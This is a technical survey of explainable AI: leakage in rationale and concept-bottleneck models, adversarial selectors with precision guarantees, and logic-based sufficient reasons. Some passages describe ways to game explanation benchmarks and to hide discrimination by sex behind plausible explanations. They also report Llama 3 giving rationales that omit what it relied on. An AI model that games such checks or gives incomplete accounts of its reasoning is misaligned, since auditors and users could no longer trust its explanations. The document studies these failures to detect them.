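1. Find out what the users and other stakeholders need to know.
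2. Turn those needs into formal problems, with requirements that a correct answer has to meet.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data for which the correct answers are known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

One example is a regulator who wants to know whether sex unduly affects a hiring model's decisions. Suppose men and women are equally able on average, but a skills test understates women's ability by five points, and the model adds five points to women's results. Sex is then a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to ability but helps the model correct the test results. Changing only the input "sex" changes the score, but men and women of equal ability get equal scores. If the law forbids any use of sex, the regulator needs to know whether changing that input changes the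 score. If the law forbids unequal treatment of equally able people, she needs to know whether such people get equal scores, which requires data on ability as well as access to the model.

The second step is the hardest to check, because nobody can formally prove that a mathematical problem captures what a user meant. Haufe and colleagues recommend that people from several disciplines and professions agree on the formulation. Writing the problem down can also reveal that it cannot be solved with the available data. They cite work by Karimi and colleagues on recommending actions that would change a model's decision, accounting for how those actions affect the person's other features. In general this requires complete knowledge of the causes behind the data, which observation alone cannot provide, so Karimi and colleagues developed methods for cases where only some of those causes are known.

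## Deciding from the explanation alone, and how the answer can leak through it

A post hoc explanation can be false because the model produces its output without using the explanation. In a select-then-predict model, such as the review classifier that passed "disappointed" to its predictor, the explanation is part of the computation, because the predictor receives only the rationale the selector picked. Similarly, the first part of a concept bottleneck model scores the input on concepts that people can name, such as "has wings", and the second part decides from those scores alone.

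### Why the argument for such models fails

These models are called faithful by construction because anything outside the rationale can affect the output only by changing the rationale. But a rationale carries information through the selector's choice of those parts over others, as well as through what the parts contain. The predictor can use both, while a reader will usually consider only the contents.

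*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that distinguishes pictures of boats from pictures of islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither is evidence for either class. The selector shows the predictor the sea if the picture contains a boat and the sky if it contains an island. The predictor answers "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and is always right because the selector has already classified the picture and signals the class through its choice of region.

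The loan decisions could work the same way. Suppose the selector shows the collateral column for everyone who should get a loan and the guarantor column for everyone else, and the predictor approves whenever it receives the collateral column. The predictor then gets all eight rows right. The applicant in row 3 has no collateral, so the explanation for her approval reads "collateral: no". This is leakage, where the predictor can get the answer from which parts were selected rather than from what those parts contain.

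### One pixel is enough

Leakage can arise without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) applied the method from *Learning to Explain*, which trains a selector and a predictor together, to handwritten digits with a limit of one pixel per image. The predictor still identified 96.0 percent of the digits. A single pixel reveals very little about a digit, but each image has 784 pixel positions for only ten digits, so the selector can reserve a different position for each digit.

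They also proved that this kind of training favours leakage. The best solution selects at most one feature per input when the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalty grows with each feature selected. A second result is that a trained selector can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can show the scan or the X-ray and omit troponin, because the choice between them already reveals whether the level was abnormal.

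To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with features removed at random, then give it the selector's rationales. Because the removal is random, EVAL-X cannot learn a code in which the choice of features signals the answer. Retraining a model on the rationales, as ROAR does with the inputs left after removal, would let that model learn the code. Jethani and colleagues' explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X.

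| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same rationales |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Explain*, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, which also trains both parts together | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4 percent is about what guessing would achieve. Two radiologists who compared four methods' rationales for 50 chest X-rays also favored REAL-X, almost always ranking it first. Their ranking is evidence of plausibility, meaning that the selected regions make medical sense.

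### An exact definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define leakage, which they call "encoding", as a difference between two probabilities. Let *e*(*x*) be the set of features that the selector picks for input *x*, and let *y* be the label. Someone who receives the features in *v* with values *a* knows that *x*<sub>v</sub> = *a*, and also that *e*(*x*) = *v*. The explanation leaks if the second fact adds information about the label:

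P( *y* | *x*<sub>v</sub> = *a*, *e*(*x*) = *v* ) ≠ P( *y* | *x*<sub>v</sub> = *a* )

for some set of explanations that has a positive probability of occurring. For row 3 of the loan table, the probability of approval given "no collateral" is 1/4, but it is 1 if one also knows that the selector chose to show collateral. The label *y* can be the true class or a model's output, depending on which of them the explanation is about. If an explanation doesn't leak, a reader who considers only the contents knows as much about the label as the predictor can.

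Puli and colleagues use this definition to check methods for evaluating explanations. In one of their examples, *a*, *b* and *c* are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label has a 90% chance of matching *a* if *c* is 1, or *b* if *c* is 0, and otherwise takes the opposite value. An explanation that shows whichever of *a* or *b* is relevant but hides *c* is leaky. Someone who sees only that *a* is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, while someone who also knows that the selector showed *a* because *c* is 1 should give it 0.9.

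The table gives an ideal evaluator's scores for four explanations. Each score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

| Explanation | Leaks? | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| *c* and the relevant flip | no | −0.33 |
| The relevant flip without *c* | yes | −0.44 |
| Always *a* | no | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | no | −0.69 |

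The explanation that scores highest under EVAL-X doesn't leak, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is always true. But if the explanation may contain only one feature, the leaky one scores highest. ROAR does worse, giving the leaky explanation the best possible score, because nothing informative remains once the relevant flip is removed.

Their replacement, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the evaluator's score. The penalty is a constant, 20 in their experiments, times the information the selection adds about the label once the contents are known. This lowers the score of the leaky explanation in the table to about −2.5. With a large enough constant, every leaky explanation scores below every non-leaky one. This standard is strict, since it ranks "always *c*", which is useless alone, above an explanation that always shows the relevant flip, which a reader might reasonably prefer.

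Puli and colleagues also found leakage in rationales from the language model Llama 3. They gave it reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt asked for the sentiment about the film and all the words the model had based its answer on. In more than 70 percent of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. A reader who sees only "resplendent" cannot tell why the model applied that word, which seems to describe the day, to the film.

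### Gaming the measures

A developer can also raise an explanation's score deliberately. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this for comprehensiveness, which measures how much deleting the rationale lowers the predicted class's score. They wrapped a text classifier in a second program that recognises whether a text is an ordinary review, a rationale alone or a review with its rationale deleted. For an ordinary review, it returns the classifier's usual output. For a review with the rationale deleted, it sets the predicted class's score to zero.

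The wrapper left the predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews unchanged, but it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the comprehensiveness of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised LIME's combined score for comprehensiveness and sufficiency from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.

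These scores are correct in a narrow sense, because deleting the highlighted words does change the wrapped model's behaviour. The problem is that the comparison set consists of texts with words deleted. No user would submit such texts, so the developer can make the model behave in any way on them.

Hsia and colleagues gamed EVAL-X too. They took the classifier's prediction for a film review and highlighted the words in it that were most typical of that class in the training data, without checking whether those words affected the prediction. With ten words highlighted, the evaluator was right 83.7 percent of the time, and with 100 it nearly matched the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5 percent.

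This is consistent with the proof that the best explanation under EVAL-X never leaks, because the proof assumes an ideal evaluator. Hsia and colleagues used a trained one, which makes mistakes that a developer can exploit. Their longer rationales may also leak very little by Puli and colleagues' definition, because a hundred words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. But the classifier may not have relied on those words. EVAL-X never runs the classifier, so it can test whether a rationale's contents support the label, but not whether the classifier used them.

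### Restated answers and overloaded concepts

A verbal rationale can give away the answer by restating it. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, discount such restatements in three steps. First, they train a small model, which is likely to pick up only crude clues, to guess the answer from the rationale alone, and they find the words its guesses depend on. They then rewrite those words to suit each possible answer. Finally, they train an evaluator to predict equally well across all the versions, so that it learns to ignore the rewritten words. The RORA score is how much the rationale raises the log-probability of the correct answer over the question alone.

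One of the questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A useful rationale is that he is a person and people can ride horses, whereas "The answer is True" explains nothing. The table compares RORA with two earlier measures on such questions. The measures use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Rationale | RORA | REV | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.138 |
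| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.406 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.406 |

Only RORA scores the facts well above the bare answer. It also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human judges. Like EVAL-X, though, it measures whether a text supports an answer, so a language model could score well with a good argument about horses even if it reached its answer in some other way.

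Concept bottlenecks can leak through the size of a number. Suppose a bird classifier gives "red beak" a score of 0.83 for one species and 0.87 for another. A reader sees a probable red beak in both cases, while the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures the excess for each concept as

max( 0, *I*(*ĉ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) ),

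where *ĉ* is the model's score for the concept, *c* is the true value, *I* is mutual information and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label. Another sign of leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses, is accuracy higher than anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer carry information about the images, and checks how accurate the retrained model is. A design called LF-CBM leaked strongly in these tests.

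*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each concept score to yes or no. Rounding limits how much information each score can carry, but several yes-or-no answers together could still encode extra information. Some other designs also feed the input directly to the second part of the model, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this bypass can greatly reduce accuracy.

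Low leakage doesn't make the concepts a faithful explanation either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the excess averaged 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's excess was low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Adding a hostile selector

Wäldchen and colleagues' remedy is to make leaky codes exploitable. Their model has three parts, named after a protocol from the theory of interactive proofs. Merlin, the helpful selector, picks a feature of the input that should lead to the right class. Morgana, the hostile selector, picks a feature of the same input that should lead to the wrong one. Arthur, the classifier, receives a feature without any sign of which selector it came from, and may answer "don't know". Here a feature can be a group of pixels or words. For the boats and islands, training would proceed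 roughly as follows:

1. The helpful selector shows sea for boats and sky for islands, and the classifier learns the code.
2. The hostile selector shows the sky from a picture of a boat, and the classifier answers "island".
3. The classifier learns to answer "don't know" to sea or sky, because either could come from either class.
4. The code no longer works, so the helpful selector has to show something that occurs in only one class, such as a sail.

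*Completeness* is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly from the helpful selector's features. *Soundness* is the share on which the hostile selector's features do not lead it to a wrong class, and "don't know" does not count as a wrong class. Both are easy to measure on test data, and the guarantees use the value for the worse of the two classes. One needs both measures because a classifier that always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness but no completeness.

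The guarantee concerns the helpful selector's *precision*. Take the feature it picks for one input, find all the inputs that contain this feature, and count how many belong to the same class. Averaging over inputs gives the average precision *p*, which sets a minimum for the mutual information between the class and the selected features:

average information ≥ *H*(class) − *H*<sub>b</sub>(*p*),

where *H*<sub>b</sub>(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). With two equally common classes, the class itself is worth 1 bit. A precision of 0.9 guarantees 0.53 bits, and a precision of 0.5, as for sea and sky, guarantees none.

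### Fish and fruit

Their first theorem assumes the best possible classifier and hostile selector, with two classes and no ambiguous cases. Let ε be the share of inputs on which the classifier either fails to pick the right class from the helpful selector's feature or picks the wrong class from the hostile selector's feature. Then one can set aside at most a share ε of the inputs so that the selected features completely determine the class of the rest.

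Wäldchen and colleagues use an artificial set of 14 pictures to show that the precision on *all* the inputs can still be below 1 − ε.

| Class | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| 2 | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

The helpful selector shows a fish for class 1 and a fruit for class 2, and the classifier answers accordingly. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, so ε is 2/14 = 1/7. But each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so the precision is 0.5 and no feature carries any information about the class. Without the two crowded pictures, each fish appears only in class 1 and each fruit only in class 2, as the theorem implies.

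The code still works because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class but are all in a single picture in the other, where the hostile selector can exploit them only once. Wäldchen and colleagues call this imbalance *asymmetric feature correlation* and measure it with a factor κ, which is 6 here. An earlier proposal, which gives the rest of each picture to a second classifier and checks that it does no better than chance, also fails on these pictures because removing a picture's only fish leaves nothing to classify.

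The second theorem allows all three parts to be imperfect. If the completeness is at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub> and the soundness at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub>, then

*p* ≥ 1 − ε<sub>c</sub> − (κ/α) ε<sub>s</sub> / ( 1 − ε<sub>c</sub> + (κ/α) ε<sub>s</sub>/*B* ).

*B* is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. The factor α compares how often the hostile and helpful selectors succeed on inputs that contain a feature they could use. In the fish and fruit example, both errors are 1/7 and α and *B* are both 1, so the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 5/14, or about 0.36, while the actual precision is 0.5.

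The guarantee depends heavily on κ and α. If both errors are 1 percent, the classes are equally common and the two selectors are equally strong, the guaranteed precision is 0.98 when κ is 1, 0.93 when κ is 6 and 0.49 when κ is 100. A precision of 0.49 guarantees no information. Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. It cannot exceed the number of features in an input, but that number is enormous if any group of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that features with a large κ are computationally hard for a selector to find, which is plausible but unproven.

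The other factor, α, is easier to control. A census record with 14 columns has only 3,432 combinations of seven columns, so a hostile selector can try them all. For images, the best option is to make the hostile selector at least as powerful as the helpful one.

### Digits, hiring and learned concepts

Wäldchen and colleagues checked the second theorem on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. The same patch of pixels recurs across these simple images, so the researchers could estimate precision by counting. For example, one patch selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. Assuming that κ is not large and that α is not close to zero, they found that the guaranteed precision was always below the estimate, as it should be. The two were close when the selector could show many pixels, but the guarantee dropped sharply for very small selections, partly because the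 classifier tended to stop identifying one of the digits.

A second experiment tested whether a developer could hide discrimination. The researchers trained a model on census records to accept only men, let the selector show one feature per person, and penalised it for showing "sex". When the hostile selector did not influence training, the selector showed education for men and working hours for women, so the explanations looked innocent while the model still discriminated. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90 percent, the selector went back to showing "sex". A heavier penalty made it hide "sex" again, but accuracy then fell to 45 percent, so the model could no longer discriminate.

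The marital status and relationship columns had been removed from these records. If they were included, the selector could use them to convey a person's sex, because a value such as "husband" is real evidence of it. The hostile selector prevents arbitrary codes, but an auditor still has to recognise columns that stand in for sex.

The method works poorly on larger images if it selects pixels, so *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) has the selectors choose from a list of concept scores instead. For photographs, the scores come from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and each selector may show 32 concepts. The table gives accuracy, which for the two selecting models is completeness.

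| Photographs | Ordinary network | Selecting pixels | Selecting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% |
| COCOLogic, with classes defined by logical rules | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% |

Soundness was at least 97.9 percent with concepts. With pixels it was above 96 percent, even where the classifier was right only 15 percent of the time, which again shows that soundness means little on its own.

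Turan and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their approach and did not calculate the guaranteed precision. Estimating precision directly requires several images with exactly the same values for the selected concepts, and CLIP's scores almost never repeat. The guarantee would also cover only the step from the concept scores to the classifier's answer. Training leaves CLIP unchanged, so it cannot create a code shared by CLIP and the classifier, but a score for "coffee" may still reflect other things in the picture.

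Even when every assumption holds, the bound covers only how informative the selected features are about the class. "Income and collateral" has a precision of 1 for the applicant in row 1, whether the classifier applies the loan rule or looks her up in a stored list. The bound also doesn't distinguish a good reason from a shortcut that works throughout the data. Turan and colleagues trained models on artificial scenes in which, for example, grey cubes went with one class. When every training scene contained the shortcut, accuracy fell from 99.4 to 94.2 percent on scenes without it. This drop was larger than that of a similar concept model trained without the hostile selector. When 5 percent of the training scenes lacked the shortcut, the drop was only 0.7 points, against 2.3 for the other model.

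The bound is also on an average. If the average precision is 0.99, at least 90 percent of inputs receive a feature with a precision of 0.9 or more, but we can't tell from the average whether a particular applicant is among the rest.

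## Sufficient reasons: explanations guaranteed by logic

A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. Its guarantee holds for each applicant individually, with no averaging. In symbols, the features in *S* form a sufficient reason for the output on *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ that agrees with *x* on *S*.

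"Income and collateral" is a sufficient reason for the approval in row 1 of the loan table, because the model approves everyone who has both. The explanation therefore doesn't rely on a code hidden in the choice of features.

Since the full list of features is always sufficient, researchers look for *minimal* reasons, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. The counterpart is a *contrastive set*, a set of features that can alter the output when changed while the others stay fixed. It is minimal if no smaller part of it can do this. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the field's usual names for the two, "abductive" and "contrastive" explanations.

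| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, has all three | approve | {income, collateral}, {income, guarantor} | {income}, {collateral, guarantor} |
| Row 4, has income only | refuse | {collateral, guarantor} | {collateral}, {guarantor} |
| Row 8, has none | refuse | {income}, {collateral, guarantor} | {income, collateral}, {income, guarantor} |

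For a refusal, the reason {income} means the applicant has no steady income. Row 8 also shows that a minimal reason need not be the smallest one, since {collateral, guarantor} is minimal but {income} is smaller.

### Each family determines the other

In every row of the table, the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set. In row 1, the contrastive sets are {income} and {collateral, guarantor}, so a sufficient reason must contain income and either collateral or guarantor. The minimal ones are therefore {income, collateral} and {income, guarantor}. Conversely, the contrastive sets are the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal sufficient reason. In row 1, such a set must contain either income or both collateral and guarantor.

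*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved that this duality holds for classifiers in general. Suppose a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive set. Changing the features in that set could then alter the output while the reason stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason. Conversely, suppose a set *S* shares a feature with every contrastive set but isn't sufficient. Then some input that agrees with *x* on *S* gets a different output. The features on which that input differs from *x* form a contrastive set that shares nothing with *S*, which contradicts the assumption about *S*.

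A feature therefore belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone can alter the output. For row 1, income is the only such feature. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a weaker version for features that matter only in combination: a feature appears in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set.

A contrastive set guarantees only that one altered input gets a different output. Ignatiev and colleagues strengthen it by adding the facts that must stay the same. For the applicant in row 4, they would start from the contrastive set {collateral}, which leads to the altered applicant in row 2. They would then find a sufficient reason for that applicant's approval that includes collateral, which is {income, collateral}. The advice would be that getting collateral while keeping a steady income guarantees the loan,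 with or without a guarantor. For the woman saving towards a balance of $14,000, such advice would show whether her age has to stay the same, but not whether a higher balance also works, because the changed features take exact values.

### Dropping features one at a time

The standard algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. For each trial it uses a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exists. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input that agrees with *x* on the remaining features but gets a different output. The algorithm keeps the feature if the solver finds a counterexample and drops it permanently if the solver proves there is none. The table shows two runs for the applicant in row 1.

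| Order of trials | First trial | Second trial | Third trial | Reason returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, collateral, income | No counterexample, drop guarantor | Row 4, keep collateral | Row 5, keep income | {income, collateral} |
| Collateral, guarantor, income | No counterexample, drop collateral | Row 4, keep guarantor | Row 5, keep income | {income, guarantor} |

The order in which features are tested for removal therefore determines which reason the applicant receives. One pass through the features is enough to reach a minimal reason. Dropping more features can only add counterexamples, so a feature that had to be kept earlier must still be kept later.

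Testing all the features separately and dropping every one that passes would be faster, but for row 1 that would drop both collateral and the guarantor, which leads to the refusal in row 4. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake by calculating a limit on how far each feature could push the score towards another class, then dropping a batch of features if their limits add up to less than the predicted class's lead. They also point out that choosing a good order for single trials is circular, since it requires knowing which features matter.

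### How hard the problem is

For a neural network, each solver query is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The deletion algorithm makes one such query per feature. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is harder because it requires choosing among all the subsets as well as ruling out counterexamples. For neural networks, this problem is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> as the problems that would be in NP for a computer that could instantly do checks such as whether a counterexample exists.

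The table draws mainly on results collected in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). "Fast" means the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find one minimal sufficient reason | Fast | One NP-complete question per feature |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard |
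| Find the smallest contrastive set | Fast | NP-hard |
| Find one minimal reason, with a small error allowed | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Results for large collections of trees, such as random forests, resemble those for neural networks.

The problem does not become easier if the reason only has to fix the output with a probability of at least δ, such as 0.95. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that deciding whether such a reason exists with at most *k* features is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete when δ is at least ½ but below 1. The NP part comes from searching through the subsets, and the PP part from counting how many ways of filling in the other features keep the output the same. Sampling can usually replace the counting unless the probability is extremely close to δ, but the search remains hard even if an approximate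 solution is enough.

Allowing an error makes the problem difficult even for decision trees, because keeping an extra feature can *lower* the probability. The applicant in row 3 has income and a guarantor but no collateral. If all eight applicants are equally likely, approval is 75 percent likely given her income alone, but only 50 percent likely given her income and lack of collateral. Suppose δ is 0.7 and the deletion algorithm tries guarantor, collateral and income in that order. It keeps the guarantor, drops collateral and keeps income, so it returns {income, guarantor}, although {income} would have been enough.

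Some models, such as neural additive models, are much easier to explain. A separate small network scores each feature, and the model adds up the scores. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a solver to bound how far each feature could lower the total if it varied. One can drop a group of features exactly when the most they could lower the total, added together, is no more than the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold. Dropping the features that could lower the total least first therefore gives the smallest sufficient reason. Once the features are sorted, the number of further solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

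However, such a model can't represent the loan rule's "collateral or a guarantor" as a joint effect on the score. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that adding joint effects among even a small, fixed number of features makes the problem Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard again.

### The networks solvers can handle

These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do better on models of moderate size. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features each. For collections of 50 trees per class, a sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average to find and contained nine features. They also explained neural networks with at most 1,121 trained parameters. Reasons for the networks' predictions averaged 20 features, and finding a contrastive set together with the facts that must stay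 fixed took 0.3 seconds on average.

For images, researchers usually weaken the claim to cover only slight changes to the pixels outside the reason. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) explains that this gives up validity over all inputs but makes it possible to use existing tools that check whether small changes to an image can alter a network's output. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proved that the duality still holds with this restriction.

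One way to check whether a set of features is sufficient is to fix those features and calculate the range of each class's score as the others vary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that scores the input (0, 1, 1) at 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If the first feature varies between 0 and 1 while the others stay fixed, the class 1 score ranges from 15 to 22 and the class 2 score from 46 to 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third features are a sufficient reason for the prediction.

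To save time, they merge similar neurons into a smaller network whose ranges are guaranteed to contain the original's. Any reason that holds for the smaller network then holds for the original, but it may be longer than necessary. In the example, the third feature alone is sufficient for the original network. With that feature alone, the merged network's ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the algorithm can't drop the second feature. Merging fewer neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the algorithm can drop it. On a set of traffic signs, this approach reduced the average time per image from about 6.5 hours to 2.8.

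Boumazouza and colleagues' method is faster, partly because their networks are small. The "two-layer" network in the table has only ten neurons in each hidden layer.

| Network | Pixels in the average reason | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, handwritten digits | 224 of 784 | 14 seconds |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
| Residual network, small colour photographs | 548 of 1,024 | about half an hour |

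For the residual network, exact methods ran out of time or memory, so these reasons are sufficient but probably not minimal. Even this network, with five convolutional layers, is far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

The weakened claim also limits what these reasons explain. For the photographs, the other pixels could change by at most 2 of the 255 steps of brightness. The 548 pixels guarantee the class only against this faint noise, so a picture that shares them but differs more elsewhere could still get another label. If no such noise in any of the pixels changes the label, the empty set is a sufficient reason, which is correct but doesn't explain why the network chose the class.

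Heuristic methods avoid most of this computation but rarely find sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors, which took about a second or less per image, and found that its explanations were sufficient for 25 percent of the digits, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the photographs, even when the other pixels could change only slightly. Anchors is designed to find rules that hold with high probability rather than certainty, so it may still succeed at its own task, but readers shouldn't take its rules as guarantees.

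### Inputs that never occur

A guarantee over all inputs also covers combinations of features that no real person has. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) considers a classifier that gives the same answer to anyone who is a woman or pregnant. "She is pregnant" and "she is a woman" are both minimal sufficient reasons, but the first is redundant if every pregnant person in the data is a woman. Ignoring such constraints can produce superfluous reasons, sometimes exponentially many.

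It can also make reasons too long. Suppose the bank accepts collateral only from people with steady income, so rows 5 and 6 never occur. Collateral alone then guarantees approval for any possible applicant, but the deletion algorithm keeps income because it still counts row 5 as a counterexample.

The obvious remedy is to tell the solver which inputs are possible, but the reason is then guaranteed only for those inputs. "Collateral is enough" would become false if the bank relaxed its policy, even if the model stayed the same. An applicant under the current policy may prefer the shorter reason, while an engineer who has to know how the model handles unexpected records needs the longer one. For photographs, nobody can specify which images are possible, and limiting how much the image may change is only a rough substitute.

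### Reasons that list almost everything

A sufficient reason can be too long to be useful. Refaeli and colleagues found that two versions of the deletion algorithm kept an average of 72 to 78 percent of the features on two credit datasets, German Credit and HELOC, even though the other features could change only slightly.

Much of the length of a sufficient reason can come from the search method. Training models so that features interacted only within small groups made it possible to compute the smallest sufficient reasons. On HELOC, these kept 21 percent of the features, while two versions of deletion kept 55 and 62 percent for the same models. The restricted models were also at least as accurate on both datasets as models that allowed every pair of features to interact. This gives lenders who want short, guaranteed reasons some evidence for choosing a restricted model from the start.

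Other models have no short sufficient reasons. If a model approves applicants who have an even number of features, changing any one feature reverses the decision, so the only sufficient reason is the full list of feature values.

### Choosing among true reasons

The order in which the algorithm tries dropping features determines which minimal reason it returns, so a bank could have it try an embarrassing feature first. If one minimal reason cites the applicant's sex and another doesn't, trying sex first would make the algorithm drop it and return an explanation that is true but doesn't mention sex.

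An auditor can guard against this by checking whether the feature appears in *any* minimal reason for the decision. Because of the duality, the auditor only needs to search the contrastive sets. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the contrastive sets can be listed quickly for a decision tree, even though listing all the sufficient reasons may be infeasible. For neural networks, *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) proves only that the question is in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, so an auditor may not get an answer for a large network. The check also covers only one applicant, so a feature that appears in none of her reasons may still decide someone else's case.

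### From pixels to prototypes

An explanation such as "these 224 pixels guarantee a 7" can be true without telling a person what the network recognised. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) calls the interpretability of such explanations "questionable" and applies the guarantee to prototype-based networks, which classify an image by its similarities to examples from their training data. A sufficient reason can consist of conditions on those similarities, such as a close match to a particular bird's wing. Any image that meets the conditions gets the same class. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the approach to more types of prototype-based network.

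These reasons are easier to read, but, as with the concept scores from CLIP, the guarantee doesn't cover how the network computes the similarities from the image. A match that seems to be based on the shape of a wing may be based on the colour of the sky behind it.

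## Shapley values and other scores fixed by axioms

A sufficient reason lists features without ranking them, so the applicant in row 1 cannot learn from either of the two minimal reasons for her approval how much more her income counted than her guarantor. An attribution assigns each feature a number. To keep these numbers from being arbitrary, one can state the properties (axioms) they must have and prove that only one set of numbers has them all. Lloyd Shapley did this in 1953 for games in which several players produce a result together and have to divide it. When researchers explain a model this way, the features are the players and the model's score is the result they produce.

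### Six orders

We start from an applicant with none of the three features (row 8) and add them one at a time, in one of six possible orders, until she has all three (row 1). In each order, the feature whose addition raises the score from 0 to 1 gets the credit.

| Order of adding | Feature that brings approval |
|---|---|
| Income, collateral, guarantor | Collateral |
| Income, guarantor, collateral | Guarantor |
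| Collateral, income, guarantor | Income |
| Collateral, guarantor, income | Income |
| Guarantor, income, collateral | Income |
| Guarantor, collateral, income | Income |

Income gets the credit in four orders out of six, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Collateral and the guarantor get 1/6 each.

The general formula needs a value function *v*, which gives a number to every set of features. Here *v*(*S*) is the score when the applicant keeps the features in *S* and the others take their baseline values. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

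φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For income and *S* = {collateral} it is 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, which is the third order in the table.

Only the Shapley values satisfy all four of these axioms:

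- *Efficiency*, also called completeness: the values add up to the difference between the full score and the baseline score.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two models.

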